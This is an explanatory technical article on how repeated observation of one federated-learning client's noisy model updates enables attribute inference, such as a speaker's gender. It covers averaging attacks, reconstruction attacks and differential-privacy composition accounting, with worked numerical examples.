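# Repeated observation of one client's model updates: attribute inference and the limits of differential privacy

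## Federated learning, attribute inference and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many phones or organisations hold, without gathering that data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called a model update. Suppose a phone helps train a model that recognises emotion in speech. Over the course of training, it sends twenty updates and adds fresh random noise to each. Somebody stores all twenty to find out the owner's gender, which the speech model does not need. The noise may well hide the owner's gender in any single update. But the gender stays the same across updates while the noise changes, so averaging all twenty keeps the trace of gender and removes much of the noise.

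The figure of twenty comes from a simulation of this attack in Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*. The simulation ran 200 rounds of training with a tenth of the clients in each round, or about twenty updates per client. Instead of real phones, the clients were speakers from three research collections of emotional speech. In two of the collections, each client was a tenth of a speaker's recordings.

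### One round, and why there are many

A round begins when the server chooses clients. A phone, for example, might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi (*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019). The server sends each chosen client the current parameters, θᵗ, and a training program. The client splits its records into small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the model's error on those records fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data, client k returns its updated parameters, θₖᵗ, or their difference from θᵗ, which gives the same information to anyone who has θᵗ. The server averages the clients' parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records, and uses the result as the shared model for the next round. McMahan, Moore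 and colleagues introduced this procedure as federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

Federated learning needs more than one round of training. McMahan and colleagues point out that if every client trained to completion and the server averaged the results only once, the averaged model could in the worst case be no better than one trained by a single client. Short local runs with frequent averaging work far better. A gradient is only useful near the parameters at which the client computed it, so the server must request new updates once the shared model has moved.

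How often the server asks the same client for an update depends on how many clients there are. Hospitals or banks that train together typically number between 2 and 100, and each may join every round, so n, the number of updates an attacker has seen from one client, can equal the number of rounds. For phones, *Advances and Open Problems* describes training that lasts 500 to 10,000 rounds but involves so many devices that each would probably take part only once. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, in which a single phone could join up to 8 of 5,000 rounds under a rule that allowed one contribution every six days.

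The number of updates per client also varies around the average. If a server picks each client with probability one tenth in each of 200 rounds, about 95% of clients will send between 12 and 28 updates. Real servers pick less evenly. In Google's older system, for example, phones that were available more often were more likely to be picked.

### Recovering a gradient from two models

An attacker who has the model before and after local training can work backwards to what the client's data contributed. Suppose the client took S steps, each of size η (the learning rate). Each step subtracted η times a gradient, so the total movement is η times the sum of S gradients, and dividing by Sη gives their average:

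$$g_k^t = \frac{\theta^t - \theta_k^t}{S\,\eta}$$

S is the number of passes over the data multiplied by the number of batches in a pass. A client that makes one pass over 80 training records in batches of 20 takes four steps, so with a learning rate of 0.0005, Sη is 0.002. If one parameter went from 0.3000 to 0.2990, the average gradient for that parameter was 0.001 / 0.002 = 0.5. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, call the result a pseudo-gradient. It is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate if the client uses momentum or adaptive step sizes. If the client added noise to θₖᵗ before sending it, the pseudo-gradient also includes that noise, divided by Sη.

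The attacker needs η and S for this, and can get both by joining as a client. Every client receives the training program and can read its settings. A wrong guess about the number of records only rescales the gradient, without changing its direction.

### Who can see an update

In the basic design, the server sees every update separately. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", but averaging does not enforce deletion. Researchers therefore usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but may store and analyse everything it receives (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024). *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind most deployed federated systems. An outsider can also see some clients' individual updates if devices transmit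 them without encryption, or if the outsider can access the memory of the component that combines them (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, *How to DP-fy ML*, 2023).

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which clients mask their updates so that the server learns only their sum. Even without it, other clients can compute only combined updates, by subtracting successive versions of the shared model they receive in the rounds they join. A sum reveals less than individual updates, but *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) warns that combined updates can still encode an individual's data unless the training is differentially private. People who use the finished product see only the final model, or just its outputs.

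Engineering choices determine which of these views an attacker has, and those choices change over time. Google's older server could access client uploads directly, so the company added secure aggregation. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training data once instead of sending model updates. The training runs inside trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps its contents secret even from the operator.

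The phone in the opening example faces the worst case, in which an observer sees each of its updates separately and knows that they all come from the same phone.

### What the attacker wants to know

Attribute inference means deducing a private characteristic of a client, or of its records, from what the client sends. To attack the speech model, the attacker takes public recordings from speakers whose gender is known, trains imitation copies of the speech model on them in the same federated way, and keeps the pseudo-gradients. The attacker labels each pseudo-gradient with the speaker's gender and trains a second model to predict that label from the pseudo-gradient. The attacker then applies the second model to the real client's updates.

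Repeated observation most directly threatens attributes of the whole client, because all the data behind every update reflects them. If only one person uses a phone, every recording on it reflects that person's voice, so every batch moves the parameters in a direction that depends partly on that voice, and so does every update the phone sends. A hospital with thousands of patients has no single gender for an attacker to infer. An attacker might instead want one patient's diagnosis, but that belongs to a single record, which influences one batch per pass and shares the update with thousands of others. A family tablet falls somewhere between these cases.

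Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *SoK* (2022), a systematisation of attacks on training data, treats attribute inference and property inference as separate risks. A trait common to a client's entire dataset closely resembles what other writers call a property, but the speech researchers call inferring it attribute inference. Here, "attribute inference" covers both the inference of attributes in the narrower sense and the inference of such dataset-wide traits.

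Membership inference instead tries to determine whether a given record or client was in the training data. A phone's participation may not be secret, since the server that receives its updates already knows it took part, but the server still doesn't know the owner's gender. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) traces the history of both membership and attribute inference in federated learning. Nasr and colleagues showed that the repeated exchange of parameters itself leaks information, even to a participant who sees only the shared models. Melis and colleagues recovered attributes unrelated to the task. *HE-OFT* (2026) attributes the strength of such attacks to the repetition of updates and proposes replacing the many rounds with a single encrypted one.

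### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the probabilities of what an observer sees. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one unit. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

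Leaving δ aside, ε = 0.1 means that an outcome can be at most about 1.1 times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics, while deep learning commonly tolerates values up to 10. A factor of 22,000 rules out very little, so any protection at that level depends in practice on real attackers learning less than the definition allows.

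The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit on the ratio. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

The protection that a given ε provides depends on the unit of privacy, which may be one recording, all the recordings of one client, or one client's data within a time window. It also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some analysts add or remove a unit, while others replace it with a different one. At equal ε, a guarantee for replacement is roughly twice as strong.

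To meet the definition of differential privacy, a client has to know its update's sensitivity, which is the furthest that replacing one unit of data could move the update. The sensitivity of a neural network's gradient has no natural limit, so the client imposes one by clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a threshold C to length C without changing its direction. If the unit is the client's whole dataset, the sensitivity is at most 2C, because replacing the dataset could at most reverse an update of length C.

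The Gaussian mechanism then adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate. For ε below 1, the classical formula for its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ is the sensitivity. Take a model with only two parameters and an update of (3, 4), which has length 5. With C = 1 the client shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), and the sensitivity is 2. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the square root comes to 4.84, so σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 19.4. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the noise multiplier, 9.7. The client might draw 12.4 and −21.7 and send (13.0, −20.9). Nobody could read (0.6, 0.8) out of that.

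### Where the noise enters

Local noise, which each client adds before sending its update, also makes the update hard for the server to read. Suppose 1,000 clients all have the clipped update (0.6, 0.8). The true sum is (600, 800), but the 1,000 separate noise draws have a combined standard deviation of 19.4 × √1,000, or about 613, so the error is about as large as the signal. With central noise, the server or some trusted component adds up the clipped updates and then adds noise once. Replacing one client still moves the sum by at most 2, so a standard deviation of 19.4 gives the same ε, and the error drops to around 3%.

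Central noise requires clients to trust the server. It protects against people who see the shared model, but not against an observer who stored the updates before the server added the noise. Daly and colleagues stated in 2024 that the guarantees for more than thirty Gboard language models assumed that the server honestly added its noise. A compromise is for each client to add a little noise, 0.61 in this example, and for secure aggregation to hide the individual updates, so that only their sum, which has enough noise in total, is revealed.

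The phone in the opening example uses local noise, and its ε describes one update. No later analysis, including averaging, can weaken a differential privacy guarantee, but the guarantee that holds after many updates is the one for everything the phone sent. Under the simplest rule, the separate ε values add up, so twenty updates at 0.5 each give a total of 10. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a single-round guarantee insufficient for training over many rounds.

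That leaves three questions about the phone. How quickly does a guess at the owner's gender improve as the number of observed updates, n, rises from one to twenty? What does the privacy budget still guarantee at each n, and does that guarantee cover gender at all? If the protection is inadequate, what can a defender do without adding so much noise that the speech model no longer works well?

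## Why averaging several updates reveals a fixed attribute

Averaging n independent measurements of the same quantity divides their random error by √n. This rule gives a simple model of the attack on the phone, which predicts the attacker's accuracy for any number of observed updates. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the formula has not been established by measurements of federated learning. It shows which quantities control the attacker's success and provides a baseline to compare real training against.

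### Reducing an update to one number

To infer the speaker's gender, the attacker reduces each update, which may contain a million parameters, to a single number. The attacker first takes the average pseudo-gradient of the female speakers in the imitation training and subtracts that of the male speakers, which gives a direction in parameter space. The attacker then measures how far each of the real client's updates lies along that direction, which is called the update's projection. With zero set halfway between the two groups, projections average +d/2 for women and −d/2 for men. A single projection varies around its group's average with standard deviation s, mainly because the client adds fresh noise each round and partly because it shuffles its records into new batches.

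Projecting an update onto one direction already removes most of the noise. The client in the earlier example added noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 to every parameter. Over a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 19,400, while the clipped update is no longer than 1. Along any one direction, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 19.4, and the attacker can ignore the noise in all other directions.

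*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) describes noisy updates in nearly this form. The expected direction of a client's gradient depends on the client's data and the current shared model, so it changes from round to round but stays correlated over time.

### The square-root rule

The attacker averages the n projections and guesses "woman" if the result is above zero. Averaging leaves the signal at d/2 and cuts the noise to s/√n. The guess is wrong only if the remaining noise pushes the average past zero, so

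$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula assumes that both genders are equally common and that the noise is normal and independent between rounds.

If d = 1 and s = 4, the noise in one update is four times the gap between the groups. The attacker's accuracy is then about 55% with one update, 71% with 20 and 89% with 100. At first, the gain over random guessing grows with the square root of n, from about 5 percentage points with one update to 10 with four and 15 with nine. The attacker needs about 29 updates for 75% accuracy, 105 for 90% and 346 for 99%. If the client doubles its noise, the attacker needs four times as many updates to reach each of these levels.

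The heavier noise in the earlier example slows the attack considerably. Even if d equalled the sensitivity of 2, the largest gap that clipping allows, the attack's accuracy would be 52% after 1 update, 59% after 20 and 70% after 100.

### Why accuracy levels off

The square-root rule implies that a patient attacker eventually reaches 100%. That cannot be right for gender, because women's voices differ from one another. Suppose each client has a typical projection of its own, which varies around the group average with standard deviation t and stays the same in every round. Averaging cannot reduce this variation, since it is part of what repeats. Accuracy becomes

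$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{t^2 + s^2/n}}\right)$$

and can never exceed Φ(d/2t). With t = 0.5 the ceiling is 84%. The attacker ends up knowing every client's typical projection almost exactly, but about one client in six has a typical projection on the wrong side of zero, and more updates only make the wrong guess more confident.

Correlated noise has the same effect. If the noise in any two rounds has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

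$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

which never falls below ρs². A correlation of only 1/64 produces the same 84% ceiling, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it to 65%.

| Updates observed | Independent noise only | With fixed variation, t = 0.5 | With noise correlation 0.1, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| 20 | 71% | 69% | 63% |
| 100 | 89% | 78% | 65% |
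| No limit | 100% | 84% | 65% |

*Accuracy in the illustrative model, with d = 1 and s = 4.*

The columns barely differ for the first few updates, so an experiment with only five updates could not show whether a ceiling exists. Fixed variation becomes as large as the remaining noise at n = s²/t², which is 64 here. Correlation that fades with time hinders the attacker less than fixed variation does. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring rounds, 0.25 between rounds two apart, and so on, there is no ceiling, but averaging a hundred updates helps only as much as averaging about 34 independent ones.

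Properly generated privacy noise is independent between rounds, so any correlation must come from the training. The client's data are an obvious source. A phone that trains on the same 80 recordings in every round reproduces their peculiarities in every update, which adds to the fixed variation.

An experiment on membership inference suggests how strong this effect can be. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, trained a classifier on shopping records held by four clients. Their attacker collected one client's successive models and recorded each one's confidence in the correct label of a record. The attacker could tell whether the record was in the client's training data 60.1% of the time with five models and 62.3% with thirty. If the observations had been independent and equally informative, the square-root rule would have predicted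 about 73% with thirty models. The shortfall is probably because some records are easy to classify in every round, whether or not the model trained on them.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on the direction along which the attacker compares updates, and the attacker can change direction as updates accumulate. With one update, privacy noise is the main source of variation and is equal in all directions, so the best direction is the line between the two group averages. After hundreds of updates, differences between individual speakers are the main source of variation, and the attacker does better with a direction in which speakers of the same gender resemble one another, even if the gap between the genders is smaller there. The final limit is the accuracy the attacker could reach from the client's updates without privacy noise.

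### Where real training departs from the model

In real training the signal changes, because the direction that separates women from men turns as the shared model improves. If it has turned by 60 degrees since the attacker computed it, projecting an update onto the old direction captures only half the signal. A server can avoid this loss because it has the shared model from every round. It can repeat the imitation training from each one, project each update onto the direction for that update's round, and average the resulting numbers instead of the updates.

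Updates also tend to shrink as training proceeds. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, tested membership inference against image classifiers trained by ten clients. The supplement to *FedMIA* (2025) gives the learning rate as 0.1 at the start, multiplied by 0.99 in each of 300 rounds, which leaves about 5% of it at the end. Suppose that the signal in the illustrative model shrinks at this rate while the client keeps adding the same amount of noise. Plain averaging then reaches its best accuracy, 79%, after about 125 updates. By the 300th it has fallen to 75%, because the later updates contribute almost as much noise as the early ones and much less signal. (Clipping can delay this, since updates longer than the threshold all come out at the same length.)

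Zhu and colleagues saw a similar curve for both their own attack and an older one that averages over rounds. Success rose quickly for most of training, then fell by about five percentage points after round 200. They suggest that the later rounds carried less useful information.

Late rounds can also be the most revealing. In another test by Zari and colleagues, on photographs in 100 categories, the attacker saw five models from one client. The attack was 64.0% accurate when the models came from the first 25 rounds and 89.5% accurate when they were spread between rounds 100 and 300. By the end of training, the classifier labelled 99% of its training images correctly but only 36% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set, which makes members easy to recognise. Inferring a speaker's gender does not depend on memorisation in the same way, so the pattern may not carry over to attribute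 inference. The test does show that an attack's accuracy depends on more than n, even within a single training run.

Changes in the client's data can make the attribute harder or easier to infer. If the phone passes from a woman to a man halfway through, the two halves of the average cancel. If the same owner keeps making new recordings, the peculiarities of each batch no longer repeat, so averaging removes them along with the other noise, and the ceiling on accuracy rises.

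### Ways to combine rounds

When every update is equally informative and the noise is independent, averaging the projections is the best the attacker can do. A simpler method is to guess the gender from each update separately and take a majority vote. This discards information, because a projection just above zero counts as much as one far above it. With d = 1, s = 4 and twenty updates, voting is about 67% accurate, compared with 71% for averaging. For weak signals, voting needs about 57% more updates to match the accuracy of averaging. However, voting limits the effect of a single extreme update.

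If some rounds are more reliable than others, the attacker should give them more weight. For an update with projection xᵢ, measured from that round's midpoint, the log-likelihood ratio compares how well "woman" and "man" explain the observation. With normal noise it equals dᵢxᵢ/sᵢ², where dᵢ is the gap between the groups in that round and sᵢ is the noise. Adding these terms over all rounds gives an accuracy of

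$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i^2}{s_i^2}}\right)$$

An extra update can no longer lower accuracy, because an uninformative one gets a weight near zero. In the example with the shrinking signal, accuracy after 300 updates is 81% instead of 75%. It would stay at 81% however long training continued, because the terms shrink so fast that all future rounds together add almost nothing.

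The weights are only as accurate as the attacker's estimates of dᵢ and sᵢ, which must come from imitation training and from the noise settings in the training program. Adding the terms also treats the rounds as independent. An attacker who overlooks fixed variation of t = 0.5 would expect 89% accuracy from a hundred updates but get 78%.

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of combining rounds, again for membership inference. Their basic score was the cosine of the angle between a client's update and the gradient of the record being tested. They set the threshold so that only one non-member in a thousand would trigger a false alarm. On one image classifier, the cosine detected 7.3% of members without averaging over rounds and 54.7% with averaging. Their own method detected 67.0%. It measures how unusual the cosine is compared with those of other clients' updates in the same round, then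 averages this measure over rounds. Such a strict threshold magnifies the differences between attacks. Across all thresholds, the probability that a member scored higher than a non-member was 0.78 without averaging, 0.85 with averaging, and 0.89 with their method.

Some attackers look at how a quantity changes instead of its average level. *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (Chang, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) uses the slope of a record's loss or confidence across rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that membership attacks based on such trajectories generally outperform those based on updates. Using the slope helps because it removes constant differences between records, such as the consistently low loss of a record that is easy to classify. But it would also remove a constant gender signal, so the method can reveal an attribute only if the attribute affects how the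 updates change.

Taking the maximum over rounds suits evidence that appears in a single round. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an observer could detect artificial clients that each took part in only one of 2,048 rounds. It compared each artificial client's update with the change in the shared model in every round and kept the largest cosine similarity, since a sudden jump is good evidence that the client was present. Averaging would have diluted the signal from that round with the 2,047 rounds in which the client was absent.

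Consider an observer who has twenty rounds of updates and wants to know whether a signal four times the size of the noise appeared in one unknown round or not at all. Taking the maximum gives the right answer about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for averaging. For a weak attribute signal present in every update, with d = 1 and s = 4, averaging is more accurate, at 71% compared with 60% for the maximum.

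### Too many noisy answers

The idea that noise fails against repeated questions predates federated learning. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of N people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they carry a certain gene. An attacker can ask how many people in a group have a 1 and receives a count that is off by at most αN. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two attacks that Dinur and Nissim found.

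In the first, the attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any assignment of bits that fits all the answers to within αN. This assignment is wrong for at most 4αN people. Suppose it gives a 0 to more than 2αN people whose true bit is 1. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and the true count and the attacker's count for it differ by more than 2αN. But both counts must lie within αN of the same answer, so they can differ by at most 2αN. The same reasoning covers people wrongly given a 1. If the answers are off by up to 5% of N, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

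The number of possible groups is 2ᴺ, so nobody could carry out this attack on a large database. The second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to N, and it finds the solution efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. But the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below √N. In a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100, or 1%. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe the general task as solving a noisy system of linear equations. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth wrote in a textbook that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

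These attacks use questions that each cover a different group, instead of averaging repeated answers to one question. The errors need not be random or independent, as long as they stay within the bound. Reusing the same noise can therefore defend against averaging but may not prevent these attacks. Diffix, a commercial database system made by Aircloak, used "sticky" noise, so that repeating a question returned the same noisy answer. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, nevertheless carried out a linear reconstruction attack on it with real data, as part of Aircloak's bug bounty programme. According to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), they used database functions to select groups that were random enough for the attack, and Aircloak responded by restricting those functions.

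A federated client that reused its noise would have a similar problem. Each new version of the shared model is effectively a new query on the same local data. If the client adds identical noise to two updates, the attacker can subtract one from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the clipped updates. The comparison with Dinur and Nissim is limited because an honest-but-curious server does not choose its queries freely and a gradient is not a simple count.

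Limiting how much an attacker can reconstruct does not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that picks half its people at random and answers every question from their data alone. It can answer a very large number of questions with errors below 5%, and an attacker could not recover 75% of the secrets, because the answers never use the other half's data. But the answers may reveal everything about the people in the chosen half. Differential privacy, which grew directly out of reconstruction attacks, rules out this scheme because its limit applies to every person in the database.

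## How the privacy budget adds up over observed updates

The phone in the opening example sends twenty updates with ε = 0.5 each, and adding these values gave a total of 10. That total is a valid but very loose guarantee. An exact calculation for the same updates and noise gives about 1.8. The rules for combining guarantees, known as composition theorems, can differ this much because some use only ε and δ, while others also use the shape of the noise.

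### Adding up epsilon and delta

If each of n releases is (ε, δ)-differentially private, all of them together are (nε, nδ)-differentially private. This result is called basic composition. When δ = 0 and the noise is independent across releases, it holds because the probability of a series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Replacing one unit of data changes each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so it changes the product by at most a factor of e^(nε). For the phone's twenty updates, with δ = 0.00001 each, the total δ is 0.0002.

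*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows with an example that this sum is the best possible bound if δ must stay at zero. Suppose a client sends twenty numbers with Laplace noise, whose probability density falls off exponentially on both sides, and replacing the client's data would lower every number by the full sensitivity. If all twenty noise draws are positive, the output is e^(20ε) times as likely under the true data as under the replacement. This happens in only about one in a million such series, so a better bound is possible if the guarantee may ignore such rare outcomes.

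In federated learning, each update depends on earlier ones, because the client computes it from a shared model that the earlier updates helped to change. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, allow for this by letting the adversary choose each question, and even the pair of datasets to compare, after seeing all the previous answers. The theorem's total still applies, provided every release uses fresh noise and meets its own guarantee regardless of what came before. Clipping lets each release meet its guarantee because it caps the length of the update for any version of the shared model.

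### Advanced composition

In 2010, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved that accepting a slightly larger δ can make the total ε much smaller. For any δ′ above zero, n releases together have a δ of nδ + δ′ and

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta')} + n\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

The total is smaller because the evidence from different releases partly cancels. One noisy output may point towards the true dataset and the next towards its neighbour, so the evidence accumulates like a random walk with a slight drift towards the truth. The square-root term accounts for the random steps, and the other term accounts for the drift. The drift grows in proportion to n, but each release adds only about ε². So when ε is small and n is moderate, the total grows roughly as √n.

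*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) gives an example of federated learning with 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 per round. Basic composition gives a total ε of 100. With δ′ = 0.0001, advanced composition gives 24.09, of which 13.6 comes from the square-root term and 10.5 from the drift term.

For the phone's twenty updates at ε = 0.5, advanced composition with δ′ = 0.00001 gives a total ε of 17.2, which is worse than the 10 from simple addition. With the same δ′, advanced composition gives a lower total than simple addition only from about 187 updates at ε = 0.5, or from 29 at ε = 0.1.

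Kairouz and colleagues found the lowest total that can be proved from ε and δ alone. Their simplified formula lowers the total in the 1,000-round example to 18.6. For the phone, their exact theorem gives about 9.9, only slightly less than simple addition gives. A lower total can't be proved from ε and δ alone because some procedures with ε = 0.5 do leak that much. In randomised response, for example, a client answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 62% for ε = 0.5, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. One of the phone's noisy updates has the same ε, but even the best possible attacker could be right only 52% of the time.

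The pair (ε, δ) does not capture this difference, so a theorem that uses only this pair must also cover randomised response. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how Ghazi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds on the total by also limiting the total variation distance, which determines how often the best possible guess is right. If the client uses Gaussian noise, an analyst can calculate the total exactly.

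### Exact accounting for Gaussian noise

The privacy of a Gaussian release can be measured by a single number, μ, which is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. This is the reciprocal of the noise multiplier, so a smaller μ means stronger privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) shows that telling two neighbouring datasets apart from the release is at least as hard as deciding whether one random draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1.

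A series of n releases with the same μ gives the same guarantee as one release with μ√n. This is the averaging attack again, in the worst case where replacing the unit of data shifts every update by the full sensitivity in a direction the attacker knows. If the noise varies between rounds, the combined value is

$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots + \mu_n^2}$$

No equally simple rule exists for releases with different values of ε and δ. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the tightest bound on their total privacy loss is #P-hard, so in practice analysts approximate it.

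Another way to keep the accounts is to follow the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the observed output is under the true dataset than under its neighbour. The losses of separate releases add up. For one Gaussian release, the loss follows a normal distribution with mean ρ = μ²/2 and variance 2ρ. Dwork and Rothblum showed in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) that the total loss of several Gaussian releases is also normal, even if they use different amounts of noise. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, a paper with the same main title, turned ρ into a privacy measure of its own, called zero-concentrated differential privacy. An analyst using it just adds the ρ of each release and converts the total at the end:

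$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

If the standard deviation of a client's noise is twice the sensitivity, then μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.125 per update. With δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is 11.5, and one update has ε = 0.125 + 2√(0.125 × 11.5), or about 2.5. Twenty updates together have ρ = 2.5 and ε = 13.2, and a hundred have ρ = 12.5 and ε = 36.5.

The conversion is simple but slightly pessimistic. Dong and colleagues and Steinke both give the exact relation between ε and δ:

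$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)$$

Here μ is the value for the whole series. Solving numerically gives ε = 2.0 for one update, 11.5 for twenty and 33.1 for a hundred.

| Updates observed | μ for the series | ε, standard conversion | ε, exact | Best possible accuracy | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
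|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 69% | 9% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 87% | 46% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 93% | 75% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 36.5 | 33.1 | 99% | 99.6% |

*Gaussian noise with μ = 0.5 per update and δ = 0.00001. The last two columns describe the best possible test between two neighbouring datasets.*

The exact ε grows by a factor of 5.8 from one update to twenty, somewhat more than √20 ≈ 4.5. In the standard conversion, one term grows with √n and the other with n, where n is the number of updates. The linear term becomes larger after about 368 updates here.

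The phone in the opening example uses heavier noise, 9.7 times the sensitivity, which makes μ about 0.10 per update and 0.46 for twenty. The exact formula then gives the total ε of 1.8. Advanced composition gives a far higher figure partly because it allows for rare outcomes twice, when it describes each Gaussian release by an ε and a δ and again when it combines them, while exact accounting does so only once. Steinke points out that each allowance adds a factor of √ln(1/δ), which is 3.4 for δ = 0.00001.

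### The best possible attack

A total ε of 13 is hard to interpret, so it helps to ask how often a perfect attacker would be right. Suppose the attacker knows that the client holds one of two neighbouring datasets, considers them equally likely, and knows everything else about the training except the noise. The best strategy is to choose whichever dataset makes the observed updates more likely. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy is at most

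$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

For μ = 0.5 per update, an attacker's best possible accuracy is about 60% with one update, 87% with twenty and 99% with a hundred. This follows the square-root rule from the previous section, where the gap between the groups, d, is now the sensitivity and the variation, s, is the privacy noise.

In the illustrative attack on gender, the clipping threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity of 2, so noise of s = 4 corresponds to μ = 0.5. The gap between women and men was only d = 1, half the largest gap that clipping allows. The attacker was therefore less accurate than the bound allows, at 55%, 71% and 89%, and needed four times the minimum number of updates to reach any given accuracy.

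The bound approaches 100% as n grows. The ceiling on gender attacks does not apply here, because an attacker who compares two fully specified datasets does not have to allow for differences between speakers. With twenty updates, an attacker might very reliably distinguish one particular woman's recordings from one particular man's, but guess a stranger's gender with only fair accuracy. The bound also applies only to changes that the unit of privacy covers, which may not include a trait present in all of a client's recordings.

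Dong and colleagues consider a μ of up to 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, and say that a μ of 6 guarantees almost nothing. A client whose updates each have a μ of 0.5 reaches a total of 1 after four updates, 3 after 36 and 6 after 144.

ε alone gives only a loose limit on an attack's accuracy. For one update with ε = 2.0, that limit is 88%, while the true limit is 60%. After twenty updates, the limit derived from ε is 99.999%, while the true limit is 87%. A large total ε therefore means that this particular guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack, but it does not prove that an attack will work.

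Average accuracy can also hide how confident an attacker is about some clients. The last column of the table shows the chance that an attacker confidently identifies the true dataset, using a test that gives a false alarm only 1% of the time. This chance rises from 3% with one update to 46% with twenty.

### Per-update and total budgets

A published ε may cover a single update or a whole training run, and the effect of observing more updates depends on which.

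If ε refers to one update, each further update that an attacker observes raises the total ε. In the example by Wei and colleagues, the total of 24 depends as much on the 1,000 rounds as on the strict-sounding ε of 0.1 per round. Assessing a client's risk therefore requires knowing how many updates it will send.

A designer can instead choose the total and work backwards. Suppose the client plans to send twenty updates and wants a total μ of 0.5. Each update can then have a μ of only 0.5/√20, or 0.11, which requires noise of 8.9 times the sensitivity rather than 2 times. The total ε is 2.0. An attacker who stores five of the updates can be right at most 55% of the time, and one who stores all twenty at most 60%. This guarantee holds even if the attacker averages the updates, because the calculation assumes the attacker has all twenty. The extra noise may make the speech model less accurate.

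The guarantee weakens gradually if the client sends more than the planned twenty updates. With forty updates, μ rises to 0.71, the total ε to 2.9 and the best possible accuracy to 64%.

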